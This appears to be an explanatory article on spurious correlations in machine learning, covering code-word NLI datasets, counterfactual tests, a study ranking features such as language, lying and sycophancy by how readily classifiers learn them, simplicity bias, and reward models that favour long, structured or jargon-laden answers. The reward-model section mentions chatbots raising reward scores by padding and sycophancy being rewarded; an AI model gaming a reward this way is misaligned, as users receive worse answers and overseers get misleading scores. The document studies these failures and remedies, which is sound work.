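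A complete search of all pairs can rule out only patterns that are detectable in pairs. Suppose each example has three code numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, and the label depends on the remainder when their sum is divided by 3. Any two of the numbers then carry 0 bits of information about the label. The same construction works with more than three numbers.

### How far balancing can go

The code-word dataset already meets Gardner and colleagues' standard, since every code word occurs equally often with each label. They acknowledge that what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary, and that people may want to control for more complex features.

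Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that there is a good place to stop balancing. Their four short reviews, which include "not good" and "not bad", have the same structure as the code-word table. The pattern in the reviews comes from the meaning of negation, while someone planted the one in the code words. Counting labels can't distinguish the two, so a procedure that balances every informative pair would remove both.

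Schwartz and Stanovsky also point to datasets whose creators filtered out easy examples. Accuracy on SWAG, a test of common sense, rose from 59% to 86% within a year or two, and on its successor HellaSWAG from 47% to 93%. They see an arms race in which larger models find ever subtler spurious correlations. This is possible, but the scores would also have risen if the newer models were better at the task.

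They also object that balancing removes useful defaults, which is the point of their gift example. They make an exception for social stereotypes, where having no default may be better.

These arguments are convincing against trying to balance everything, but not against less ambitious repairs. Schwartz and Stanovsky themselves accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalisation. Someone who knows about the code words could also reassign them so that all nine combinations occur equally often with each label. The sentences would still determine the label, so a model could still learn the task. But someone has to find the pattern first. Repairs aimed at one part of the input may not help with patterns that need both parts. When Dancette and colleagues tried seven existing methods for reducing bias, accuracy on their 63,298 questions changed by between −1.7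 and +0.5 points. The same methods had gained 5 to 20 points on a benchmark built around question-only cues.

### Changing one code word

Suppose a model uses only the code words. If we replace A with C in a pair that has A and B, the model's answer changes from "entailment" to "contradiction", although the sentences still mean the same thing. So a counterfactual test on a single word can show that a model relies on that word, even if the word on its own carries 0 bits about the label.

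Overall rates would hide this, as they did for the spam filter that used the line in opposite ways. Replacing A with C in all 300 examples that contain A changes every answer but still leaves 100 of each kind. The test must also use complete pairs, because A next to an empty hypothesis gives the model no reason to prefer any label. Changing both code words at once is less reliable, since C and D also mean "entailment" and half of the possible double changes leave the answer the same.

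The random premise swaps that Elazar and colleagues used would be misleading here. The new premise has the same code word a third of the time, so the model would change its answer on about 67% of swaps. A model that doesn't use the meaning of either sentence would therefore change its answer about as often as some of the competent MNLI models did. Rewriting the premise by hand, as Srikanth and Rudinger did, would expose such a model if the writer left the code word in place.

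To show that the model uses the pair, and doesn't just add up separate effects of the two words, an experimenter needs four versions of the same example. Let f be the probability the model gives to "entailment". Then

f(A, B) − f(C, B) − f(A, D) + f(C, D)

is zero if each word adds a fixed amount to f regardless of the other. For the code-word model it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2.

This assumes that the experimenter knows which words to change, and no single-word statistic would suggest A. An experimenter who doesn't know could mask each word in turn, which takes 20 extra runs for a 20-word example. Masking every pair takes 190, and the number grows quickly for longer texts and larger combinations. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) masks many words at a time in a planned pattern and uses the outputs to find which combinations matter. In "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that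 score words separately treat "never" and "fails" as positive, while SPEX identifies the two as a unit.

SPEX still needs about 20,000 runs for a single input with 100 parts. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many because it assumes that when a large combination matters, smaller parts of it usually do too. The code words fit this assumption. Neither correlates with the label across the dataset, but within one example, masking either word removes the information the model needs, so each has an effect of its own. Someone still has to decide whether a combination is spurious, and *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that researchers find the combinations SPEX reports hard to interpret.

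## Two cues that always occur together

In the code-word dataset, neither word alone gave a model any information about the label. The opposite problem arises when two cues each give the label away completely. Suppose someone wants a classifier that separates passages containing computer code from ordinary prose, but all the code passages they collected are in Spanish and all the prose is in English:

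| | Contains code | Prose only |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 500 passages, label X | none |
| English | none | 500 passages, label Y |

"Spanish" and "contains code" occur in the same 500 passages, so any statistic relating a cue to a label is the same for both. With label X, each has a PMI of 0.69, a z-statistic of 22.4 and an infinite odds ratio. More data of the same kind would not separate them. Passages with and without code can't be compared within a language, because no language has both. Accuracy on new passages from the same source would not separate the cues either, because a rule based on either one scores 100%.

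The two rules disagree only on the missing combinations, Spanish prose and English code. A classifier that learned to detect Spanish outputs X for Spanish prose, while one that learned to detect code outputs Y. In a 2026 study from Redwood Research, a language model fine-tuned on Spanish code and English prose chose its output by language when it was given the missing combinations. An engineer who wanted a code detector would have ended up with a Spanish detector that had a perfect test score.

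The passages in the missing combinations were new texts, not edited versions of old ones, so they don't form strict counterfactual pairs. But the reasoning is similar. If a classifier labels Spanish prose differently from English prose, and the two sets are otherwise alike, the language must be causing the difference.

### Measuring feature strength

The researchers repeated this experiment with 37 cues, which they call features, ranging from language and the use of capitals to hedging, sycophancy and lying. Of the 666 possible pairs, 663 were usable. Each usable pair can occur in two ways (for example, Spanish with code or Spanish with prose), which gives 1,326 training contests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, using the same topics for both labels, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each passage had the intended features. The researchers studied Qwen3-1.7B, a small language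 model with 1.7 billion parameters.

The researchers trained two main kinds of classifier. One is the whole model, fine-tuned to answer X or Y after reading a passage. The other is a linear probe, which leaves the model unchanged. The probe averages the model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while reading) over the passage and learns a weighted sum that separates the two labels.

To score a contest between features A and B, the researchers use the log-odds on the missing combinations:

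L = ln [ P(the label A indicates) / P(the label B indicates) ]

They average L within each of the two missing combinations and then average the two results. A positive margin means the classifier follows A. For example, suppose a classifier follows language with probability 99% on Spanish prose and 95% on English code. The log-odds are ln(99/1) = 4.6 and ln(95/5) = 2.9, so the margin in favor of language is about 3.8 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

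Using both combinations cancels out any overall bias towards one label. A classifier that outputs X with 99% probability for every input scores +4.6 for language on Spanish prose and −4.6 on English code, so its margin is zero.

Each feature then gets a single number, its strength s, chosen so that the following holds as closely as possible across all contests:

margin of A over B ≈ s(A) − s(B)

Elo ratings in chess work similarly. If language beats code by 6 nats and code beats lying by 5, language should beat lying by 11. There could easily have been cycles, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, but these were rare. When A beat B and B beat C, A also beat C in 98.4% of fine-tuning cases and 99.7% of probe cases.

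The researchers also left out one pair at a time, recomputed the strengths from the other pairs, and predicted the missing result. They predicted the winner correctly in 92.4% of pairs for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes. This is good evidence that the strengths carry over to new pairings of the same features. A feature outside the 37 would need to be tested against other features before its strength could be estimated.

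### Which features are weak

Language and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits, are among the strongest features. Both affect nearly every word of a passage. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and references to being an AI are among the weakest.

This is a problem for anyone who trains a classifier to detect lying. In one contest, the false training texts were always emotional and the true ones unemotional. The researchers tested the classifier on a calm passage in which every sentence was false, including one about a copper pipe that drains the Mediterranean beneath Gibraltar. The classifier gave the passage the label used in training for true, unemotional text, by 5.6 nats, or odds of about 270 to 1.

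Making the weaker feature more obvious moved fine-tuned models towards it by about 3.7 nats on average, enough to change the winner in 58% of near-ties. Probes moved by only 0.22 nats, and the winner changed in one of 663 contests. Model size also matters. In a 27-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning strengthened all the safety-related features, especially harmfulness, which gained the most.

A margin near zero is hard to interpret because the model may be balancing the two cues or ignoring both. In about 40% of near-tie runs, the fine-tuned model gave almost every passage the same label and used neither cue. Telling the two cases apart requires looking at the two missing combinations separately.

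### What predicts strength

For probes, a short calculation explains most of the ranking. Suppose each feature shifts a passage's average activations by a fixed amount, whatever else the passage contains. Let m be the midpoint, and let a and b be the shifts from features A and B. Passages labelled X then lie at m + a + b, and those labelled Y at m − a − b. A probe with a strong penalty on large weights points roughly from one group to the other, along a + b. A passage with A's X value and B's Y value lies at m + a − b, and its score relative to the midpoint is

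(a + b) · (a − b) = |a|² − |b|².

The probe therefore relies on whichever feature shifts the activations further. The measurements broadly support this, since the size of a feature's shift in the original model predicts well how strongly probes rely on it, even for unusual features such as a planted random string.

It predicts fine-tuning less well. A single planted word hardly changes an average over the whole passage, but fine-tuning may teach the model to look for that word. The researchers suggest this explanation but couldn't confirm it. The shift at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, predicts fine-tuning better. Its rank correlation with fine-tuning strength is 0.85, compared with 0.63 for the average over the passage.

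Activation differences are a third kind of evidence. They differ from dataset statistics because computing them requires running a model, and from counterfactual tests because they come from the original model rather than the trained classifier's outputs. They can predict which of two cues that always occur together a classifier will learn, though they may be wrong in any particular case. This method still requires new data. To isolate one feature's shift, the researchers averaged over all four combinations, so they needed Spanish prose and English code.

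### Reversing the pairing

If strength alone determined which feature a model learns, it wouldn't matter which values of the two features go together. For probes, the calculation above gives |a|² − |b|² either way, but fine-tuning produced some exceptions. One model learned mood when trained to distinguish confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones, but learned confidence when trained to distinguish confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones. The features are equally predictive in both datasets, so neither counting nor assigning each feature a single strength would have revealed the change.

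Sycophancy also reversed order with hedging and with the use of parentheses. Reversals usually involved features whose activations were correlated, but many correlated pairs did not reverse, and the researchers found no rule that distinguished the pairs that did from those that didn't. Retraining on identical data sometimes also changed which feature ranked higher, so a reversal between closely matched features needs several runs to be convincing.

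### Naming the intended feature

A developer who knows which feature the classifier should detect can name it in the prompt. The researchers did this in both training and testing. For example, they asked the model to classify passages by how many specific figures they contain and to ignore everything else. Fine-tuned models relied more on the named feature in the large majority of cases, including most of those where they had favoured the other feature. In the 27-billion-parameter model, this worked even for lying. However, the models relied less on a few of the strongest features, such as leetspeak, when the prompt named them. Naming a feature barely changed which one the probes relied on, even though the model read the instruction before the passage.

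Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, found more mixed results for models that learn from examples in a prompt, without any change to their weights. They gave two versions of GPT-3 sixteen examples in which two features matched the labels equally well, then tested them on inputs where the features disagreed. An instruction naming the less usual feature, such as length instead of sentiment, raised that feature's share of the predictions from 30.5% to 54.7% in the version trained to follow instructions, but lowered it slightly in the original version. Instructions also worked much better for some features than for others. In MNLI, the version trained to follow instructions was easily steered towards using a text's genre, but not the word overlap between the two sentences.

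### How reliable the study is

A human designed the experiments in the feature-strength study and wrote the report, but AI systems did most of the work in between. Nobody reviewed the code in detail. The lead researcher thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but is about 80% confident that the overall story is right. The main worry is the procedure that generated the passages, which the researcher only spot-checked.

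The passages could contain unintended cues that occur with a feature. Length is one candidate, since the researchers matched it in the test passages but not in the training passages. But length predicted the winner only 53% of the time, barely better than chance, so it probably doesn't explain the ranking. On a sample of 100 pairs, the ranking was also fairly similar in four other models, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 for probes and 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning. It seems reasonable to trust the broad pattern more than the position of any one feature.

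### Simplicity bias

Long before this study, researchers had seen models learn one of two equally good cues and neglect the other. They usually call this simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple rules before complex ones. NC State's *New Technique Overcomes Spurious Correlations Problem in AI* gives the example of a dog classifier trained on photos where many of the dogs wear collars. A collar is simpler to recognise than ears or fur, so the classifier may learn to rely on collars and then label a cat wearing one as a dog.

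In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) placed a handwritten digit above a photo, so that a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four image models learned to use only the digit. Replacing the photos at random did not affect their answers, although one of the models reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photos alone.

In another experiment, the simple feature was a number whose sign matched the label 95% of the time. Each complex feature was a number that always determined the label, but its values fell into seven alternating bands of positive and negative examples. Small networks scored about 95% on new data, and randomising the simple feature cut this to 50%, which showed that they had ignored the complex features. The same networks reached 100% when Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, so the complex ones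 weren't too hard to learn. Ranking the features by how well they predict the label would have put the simple feature last, even though it was the one the networks used.

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) used nearly the same design as the feature-strength study, but with images. In training, an object's colour, shape, size and orientation each determined the label. Three kinds of network all relied mainly on colour, or on size when the researchers left colour out. With photos of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, followed by gender and then age. None of these three cues accounted for the networks' perfect scores on ordinary test photos, so the networks probably used another cue that nobody had labelled. Any test that looks only at the cues its designers thought of could miss a cue in the same way.

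Scimeca and colleagues argue that training is more likely to reach a simple rule because far more settings of a network's weights produce simple rules than complex ones. But networks don't always learn the simpler rule. *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (2024) constructs data in which one feature separates the labels with a straight line and another needs a curve. When the straight-line feature lay in a direction to which the network's architecture responds weakly, the network learned the curved one.

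### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data, which a dataset statistic can measure. Availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. In the Spanish code example, the two features are equally predictive, so any difference in what the model learns must come from something else, such as availability.

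To vary the two separately, Hermann and colleagues generated inputs from two hidden features and amplified one to make it more available. They compared each trained network with the best possible classifier for the same data, since some use of the less predictive feature can be justified. When one feature was right 90% of the time and the other 85%, amplifying the weaker predictor 64 times as much as the stronger one biased the networks towards the weaker one. Deeper networks were more biased.

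They also derived a formula for a simplified two-layer network. Let a be a feature's amplification and μ the distance of each label's average from zero, in standard deviations. The network is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 if

a₁²μ₁² > a₂²μ₂².

A predictivity of 90% corresponds to a μ of 1.28, and 85% to 1.04. By this formula, the less predictive feature overtakes the more predictive one once its amplification is about 24% greater. The derivation relies on several approximations, so this exact threshold may not apply to a real model. But the derivation shows how a small advantage in availability could outweigh a difference in predictivity.

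Linear models showed little bias in these experiments, which seems to conflict with the behaviour of the linear probes above. The probes' penalty on large weights probably explains the difference. It favours the feature that is already larger, whereas a linear model without the penalty can give a faint feature a large weight.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a condition for imperfect correlations. If the cue agrees with the label in a share α of the training examples, a simplified network learns the cue first when

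cue strength × (2α − 1) > strength of the intended feature.

With 95% agreement, the cue needs to be 1.11 times as strong as the intended feature for the model to learn the cue first. With 60% agreement, it needs to be five times as strong. With 100% agreement, the model learns the stronger feature first, as in the Spanish code case. The theorem covers only the early part of training, and a model may still learn the intended feature later.

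Whether it does could depend on how much data there is. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as finding the shortest description of the labels, made up of a rule and a list of corrections to it. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and is right 95% of the time, while the intended rule takes 1,000 bits and is always right. Correcting the shortcut takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the intended rule gives the shorter description after about 3,100 examples. If the shortcut is also always right, it needs no corrections and gives the shorter description however much data there is. Marty and colleagues found that networks changed features in the predicted order on partly synthetic data. Shah and colleagues' networks never switched to the perfect features, though they may have had too few examples.

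Availability is harder to measure outside a designed experiment. According to *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a cue's measured availability rises when the cue correlates more strongly with the label, so availability and correlation with the label are not fully separate in practice. The measure can also miss a second shortcut that a model learns after the first.

### What pretraining changes

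A feature that is hard to extract from raw text may be easy to extract from a language model's activations. Si and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which fine-tuned models tended to use the features that a probe could extract most easily. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends this finding to models trained with rewards instead of labelled examples.

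However, a model may not use a feature even if it can extract it. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa on sentences whose labels matched both a grammatical feature and a superficial one. In one task, the main verb ended in "-ing" exactly when "the" came before "a". Versions pretrained on as little as a million words could learn many of the grammatical features when nothing else predicted the label. But when both cues predicted the label, every version pretrained on a billion words or fewer mostly used the superficial one. Only the public version, pretrained on about 30 billion words, used the grammatical feature with some regularity, and it still often used the superficial one.

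The two versions of GPT-3 that Si and colleagues tested also relied on different cues after seeing the same kind of examples. When genre and entailment both matched the labels in MNLI, and the test cases contrasted government documents with fiction, the original version followed genre in 87.9% of cases and the instruction-trained version in only 28.7%. So what a model learns from a dataset depends partly on biases it inherits from pretraining.

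### Adding the missing combinations

The most direct fix is to add examples in which the two cues disagree. Warstadt and colleagues found that a few could be enough. In a task where the model could rely on either irregular past-tense verbs or title-case capitals, the public RoBERTa switched to using the verbs when 10 of the 10,000 training examples were of this kind. Versions pretrained on 100 million or a billion words needed about 100.

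In the feature-strength study, the number of counterexamples mattered more than their share of the training data. The researchers also added one missing combination to the training data, such as Spanish prose with the label for prose, and tested the classifier on the other missing combination. There, the classifier followed the intended feature in 69% of pairs. Adding the combination consistently failed when the unwanted feature was more than about 12.7 nats stronger than the intended one, and most of the failures involved behaviours such as lying. It barely helped against leetspeak.

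## Reward models that prefer long, structured or vague answers

Developers often train a chatbot to give answers that a reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives extra points for length, the chatbot can raise its score by padding. It is hard to tell from ordinary data whether a reward model favors length itself, because longer answers are often better in other ways.

### Learning from chosen and rejected answers

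A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt. Someone compares the two, and the dataset records which answer they chose and which they rejected. The usual training method uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If W(Q, R) is the score of answer R to prompt Q, then

P(R₁ preferred to R₂) = σ(W(Q, R₁) − W(Q, R₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the model's weights so that the formula assigns a high probability to the choices people made.

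Only the difference between the two answers' scores matters, so a cue that both answers share cancels out. For example, if both answers are bulleted lists, the model learns nothing about lists from that pair. The useful dataset statistic is therefore how often an answer with the cue beats an answer without it.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, analysed 2,500 pairs of answers from the Skywork collection, which developers have used to train several popular reward models. When only one answer in a pair was structured, for example as a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time.

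A Bradley-Terry model with no other information about the answers would fit these figures by adding 0.64 points for structure and 0.18 for jargon. But the figures don't show why those answers won, since a structured answer may also be more complete.

### Why one rewrite gives a biased estimate

When asked to make a counterfactual pair by changing only the cue in an answer, language models tend to tidy up the rest of the answer too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by rewriting twice. It compares the first rewrite with a second one that puts the cue back, and leaves the original out of the comparison.

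To see why this works, suppose that the original has the cue, and that a score is the sum of two parts. One part depends on the cue, and the other, e, depends on incidental properties such as spelling. The original has an incidental part e₀, and anything the language model rewrites has e₁ on average. The two comparisons are then

original − first rewrite = effect of the cue + (e₀ − e₁)

second rewrite − first rewrite = effect of the cue + (e₁ − e₁) = effect of the cue.

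Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews, with a cue that shouldn't matter: whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that do. These are the scores for two of the reviews:

| | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

GPT-4o corrected the typos in the first review when it changed the opening, so comparing the review with a single rewrite makes starting with a vowel appear to lower the score by 2.0 points. The two rewrites both have correct spelling, and their scores are the same. Across the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate and a plain comparison of average scores both became more negative as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

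The method assumes that the side effects of rewriting are the same whether the language model adds or removes the cue, and that they raise or lower the score without changing how much the cue affects it. Reber and colleagues prove that the method works under these assumptions, but don't argue that the assumptions always hold.

When Reber and colleagues applied the method to leading reward models, length had a much smaller effect than a comparison of average scores suggested. They think much of the "length bias" may be an artifact of how people measured it. One model, designed to correct another's length bias, had improved less than it first appeared.

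### Models and people on the same pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewriting to make pairs of answers for five cues: length, structure, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing too readily with the user) and vagueness. For a question about the benefits of exercise, the structured version numbers the benefits, and the jargon version mentions "adipocyte lipolysis". Each cue had 100 questions, most of them from real chatbot users. The sycophancy questions were machine-written and expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?"

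The study tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork pairs. It also used three general language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to pick the better answer. Three people judged each pair, and their majority vote was the standard.

Averaged over the five cues, the reward models' choice conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. The conflict was smallest for structure, at 12.6%. The models preferred the structured answer 89.5% of the time, and people preferred it about as often. For length, people disliked the padding and chose the padded answer in only 33.7% of pairs, while the models chose it in 60.1%. With about 100 pairs, 60.1% is barely distinguishable from no preference, which fits the small length effects that Reber and colleagues found.

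The models failed differently on jargon. They had no overall preference for it, choosing the jargon version in 47.5% of pairs, while people chose it in 20.9%. The models' choices conflicted with people's in more than half of pairs, compared with the roughly 49% expected if the two were unrelated. The models' choices on these pairs therefore didn't usefully predict which answer people would prefer.

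Human judgments are a weak standard for some cues. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. Three people voting by coin toss would average 75%. After the researchers dropped ties and three-way splits, the rates were 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. At that level, a majority vote on a single pair is close to noise, and even an excellent model would often disagree with it. The rate for vagueness was higher, at 85.7%, but the judges were three of the researchers, who regarded vagueness as a flaw from the start.

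The pairs also differ in more than the cue. To add jargon, the language model had to write an answer that suits a technically proficient audience, and to remove it, one that non-experts can easily follow, so the two versions address different readers. To remove vagueness, the model had to pick the most relevant point and go into depth, which is not the reverse of adding vague statements. This makes Reber and colleagues' first assumption somewhat less plausible. Their proof also concerns average scores, and an error that cancels on average can still change which answer wins a particular pair. The conflict with human judges remains, since people and models read the same two texts, but the named cue may not explain all of it.

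### Whether models amplify the training data

In the study's best-known result, having the cue correlates at −0.12 with people's preferences and at +0.36 with those of a strong reward model, averaged over the five cues. Both correlations come from the rewritten pairs, which the model never saw in training. They show that the model and the judges disagree but not where the disagreement came from, so they don't establish that the model magnified a weak pattern in its training data.

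Evidence for the claim about amplification has to come from the 2,500 training pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues plot the correlations for these pairs but don't give their numerical values. They describe the correlations for structure and jargon as positive, and those for length, sycophancy and vagueness as close to the human values on the rewritten pairs. The human value for length is −0.09.

The percentages give a rough estimate of the other two correlations. If an answer with the cue wins a share p of the pairs where only one answer has it, the correlation within those pairs is 2p − 1. This gives 0.31 for structure and 0.09 for jargon. Over all 2,500 pairs the correlations would be weaker, because the answers in the remaining pairs don't differ in the cue.

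The structured answer won in 65.5% of the training pairs and 89.5% of the rewritten ones, but this increase in wins doesn't establish amplification. A model that had learned exactly the right amount from the data could produce it. In the training pairs, a bonus of 0.64 points competes with every other difference between the two answers. A perfect counterfactual pair has no other differences, so even a bonus of 0.01 would make the structured answer win every time. Showing amplification would require comparing the size of the score difference with the bonus that the training data justify.

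The models did not amplify the preference for jargon. They chose it slightly less often on the rewritten pairs (47.5%) than people had in the training data (54.4%). They differed from human judges because people turned against jargon once it was the main difference between the answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that isolating a cue makes it more noticeable.

Length is the best evidence for the claim. It correlated at +0.67 with the model's choices on the rewritten pairs, although longer answers had no advantage in the training pairs. Counting wins can exaggerate a small preference but can't reverse it, so this model rewards length more than we would expect from the length statistic alone. The exact figures deserve some caution, because a human preference rate of 33.7% would correspond to a correlation of −0.33 by the formula above, not −0.09. The rates and the correlations must come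 from somewhat different calculations.

So the evidence supports only the claim that at least one cue influences a model more than its own correlation with the labels suggests, not that models amplify cues in general. The extra influence might come from the language model's earlier training, like some of the cues in the previous section, or from the other 77,500 pairs. It could also come from correlations between length and other properties of the answers. A statistic for length alone can't detect this last effect, but the effect can be worked out mathematically.

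### Correct preferences and unlimited data

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, argue that preference training will almost always put some weight on a spurious feature that correlates with people's choices, even if people judge by quality alone and the data is unlimited. They analyse direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the pairs without a separate reward model. DPO implicitly scores an answer by how much more probable training has made it, and the score differences go into the same σ formula as before.

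The proof makes three main assumptions:

- Changing a spurious feature, with quality held fixed, would not change anyone's preference.
- The score is a weighted sum of fixed features, and training changes only the weights.
- Score differences stay small, so that the σ curve is nearly a straight line.

Take one feature for quality and one for length. Let c be the winner's lead over the loser in quality, and let s be +1 if the winner is the longer answer and −1 if it is the shorter one. Solving for the point where training settles gives

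weight on length ∝ E[c²] × E[s] − E[cs] × E[c],

where E is the average over all pairs. Moya and colleagues identify two sources of spurious weight. One is mean bias, where winners tend to be longer (E[s] is not zero). The other is leakage, where a lead in length goes with a lead in quality (E[cs] is not zero), so that some of the weight meant for quality ends up on length. Leakage can operate even if longer answers win exactly half the time. The number of pairs doesn't appear in the formula, so more data of the same kind only brings the model closer to the same wrong weight.

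The theorem has an important exception. The weight is only "generically" non-zero, because the two terms can cancel. Suppose the better answer leads by 1 point of quality in half of the pairs and by 3 points in the other half, and is longer in 90% of pairs. Two groups of annotators ignore length, and each picks the better answer 60% of the time overall. The first group is equally accurate at both leads, while the second is right 55% of the time when the lead is 1 point and 65% when it is 3 points.

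| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer wins | 58% | 58% |
| E[c²] | 5 | 5 |
| E[s] | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| E[cs] | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| E[c] | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| E[c²] × E[s] − E[cs] × E[c] | 0.16 | 0 |

The first group's data lead the model to put a weight of about 0.13 on length and 0.12 on each point of quality, so a longer answer scores slightly higher than a shorter one that is a point better. The second group's data produce no weight on length. Those annotators choose almost exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, so once the model has the right weight on quality, length doesn't help it predict their choices.

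So correlation with people's choices isn't enough by itself to give length weight. In the first dataset, length gets weight because the formula describes the annotators slightly wrongly and length happens to make up for part of the error. Real annotators are unlikely to fit the formula exactly, so Moya and colleagues are right to expect some spurious weight in practice. But the theorem sets no minimum for that weight, and the statistic for length doesn't help to estimate it, since it is 58% in both datasets.

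### Neural networks and hotels

In linear models, which satisfy the assumptions best, the weights on the spurious features matched the formula. Moya and colleagues then trained a small neural network on features they had mixed together, so quality and the spurious features were no longer separate inputs. When they reversed the spurious correlation in the test data, the network chose the better option only about 25% of the time. Enlarging the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs didn't help.

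For a more realistic test, they fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model to choose between two hotels. The right answer depended on features such as price, rating and distance. Lobby size, the number of employees and the building's age were irrelevant, but almost always favoured the better hotel in the training data. The last row of the table shows the results of tie training, a remedy that Moya and colleagues propose.

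| Training | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Ordinary pairs and ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The first row is good evidence that the model relied on the irrelevant details, since its accuracy fell further when those details pointed the wrong way than when they were uninformative. It is weaker evidence for the theorem, because score differences in such a model need not be small and most training methods would probably pick up a correlation this strong. The hotels are also synthetic, and Moya and colleagues list natural preference data as the next step.

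### Training on ties

A tie is a pair of options that are equally good but differ in spurious features. In tie training, someone adds ties to the dataset and picks the winner of each at random. If m is the difference between the two scores, the average loss on a tie is

−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)],

which is lowest when m is zero. The model can bring m towards zero only by reducing the weight on whatever distinguishes the two options. Quality is the same for both, so the tie puts no direct pressure on the weight for quality.

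If ties between a longer and a shorter answer make up a quarter of the pairs in the first group's dataset above, the weight on length falls from 0.13 to 0.08. The weight on quality rises from 0.12 to 0.14, so the shorter answer that is a point better now scores higher than the longer one.

In the hotel experiment, training on ties raised accuracy from 64.2% to 86.7% when the correlation was reversed, with no loss on ordinary pairs. Oddly, the tie-trained model did better when the correlation was reversed than when it was absent, whereas a model that still favoured large lobbies should do worse. Either the ties made the model slightly prefer small lobbies, or the reversed test was easier for some other reason.

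Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Selective Tie Learning* that a tie has no effect if the model already scores both answers equally. They train on ordinary pairs first, then select the ties with the largest score differences. This reduced reliance on spurious features about as much as random selection did, with fewer ties. The score difference on a tie is also a counterfactual measurement, because the two answers differ only in their spurious features. To measure overall reliance, the researchers average the squared differences, so that opposite effects don't cancel out.

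### Penalising the cue

Bharadwaj and colleagues used a blunter remedy. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the cue and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, so the version with the cue always lost. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per cue, with some ordinary examples added for structure and jargon. The average rate of conflict with human judges fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but the five cues differed a great deal:

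| Cue | Change in conflict with people (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance variation. The increases for sycophancy and structure could be due to chance, but Bharadwaj and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Before the extra training, the models already chose sycophantic answers less often than people did and structured answers about as often, so lowering both rates moved the models away from the human judges. The models' average score on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed, so the extra training did little damage elsewhere.

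This intervention on the training data shows that a few hundred examples can change a reward model's preferences. It doesn't show that the original preferences came from the Skywork pairs. Testing that would require balancing the cue in those pairs, training a new model on them and checking whether the preference still appears.

The remedy can also overcorrect, because the added answers always lose and training can keep lowering the score for structure after the model has become indifferent to it. Training on ties avoids this because the loss on a tie is lowest when the model scores both answers equally. But indifference to structure would be the wrong target if people find lists easier to use. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs, people preferred the structured answer about nine times in ten, so the two answers weren't tied.

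Judges who label answers as tied can also be consistently wrong. A judge who is impressed by length will call a long answer and a better short one a tie, and training on that pair teaches the model to overlook a real difference in quality. A discussion under the post *Tie Training Can Make DPO/RLHF-Trained AIs Generalize Better* describes the same limit. If a careful judge can only assess whether an answer looks good on close inspection, training on ties will reduce the weight on what looks good at a glance, but it can't correct the careful judge's own mistakes.

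## Image classifiers with planted cues

Cues such as an answer's length or whether it contains a list are easy to count in a set of preference pairs because anyone can measure them directly from the text. Cues in images are harder to count because an image contains only pixels. To find out how often a hospital's stamp appears on X-rays of sick patients, someone first has to notice the stamp and label the X-rays that have it.

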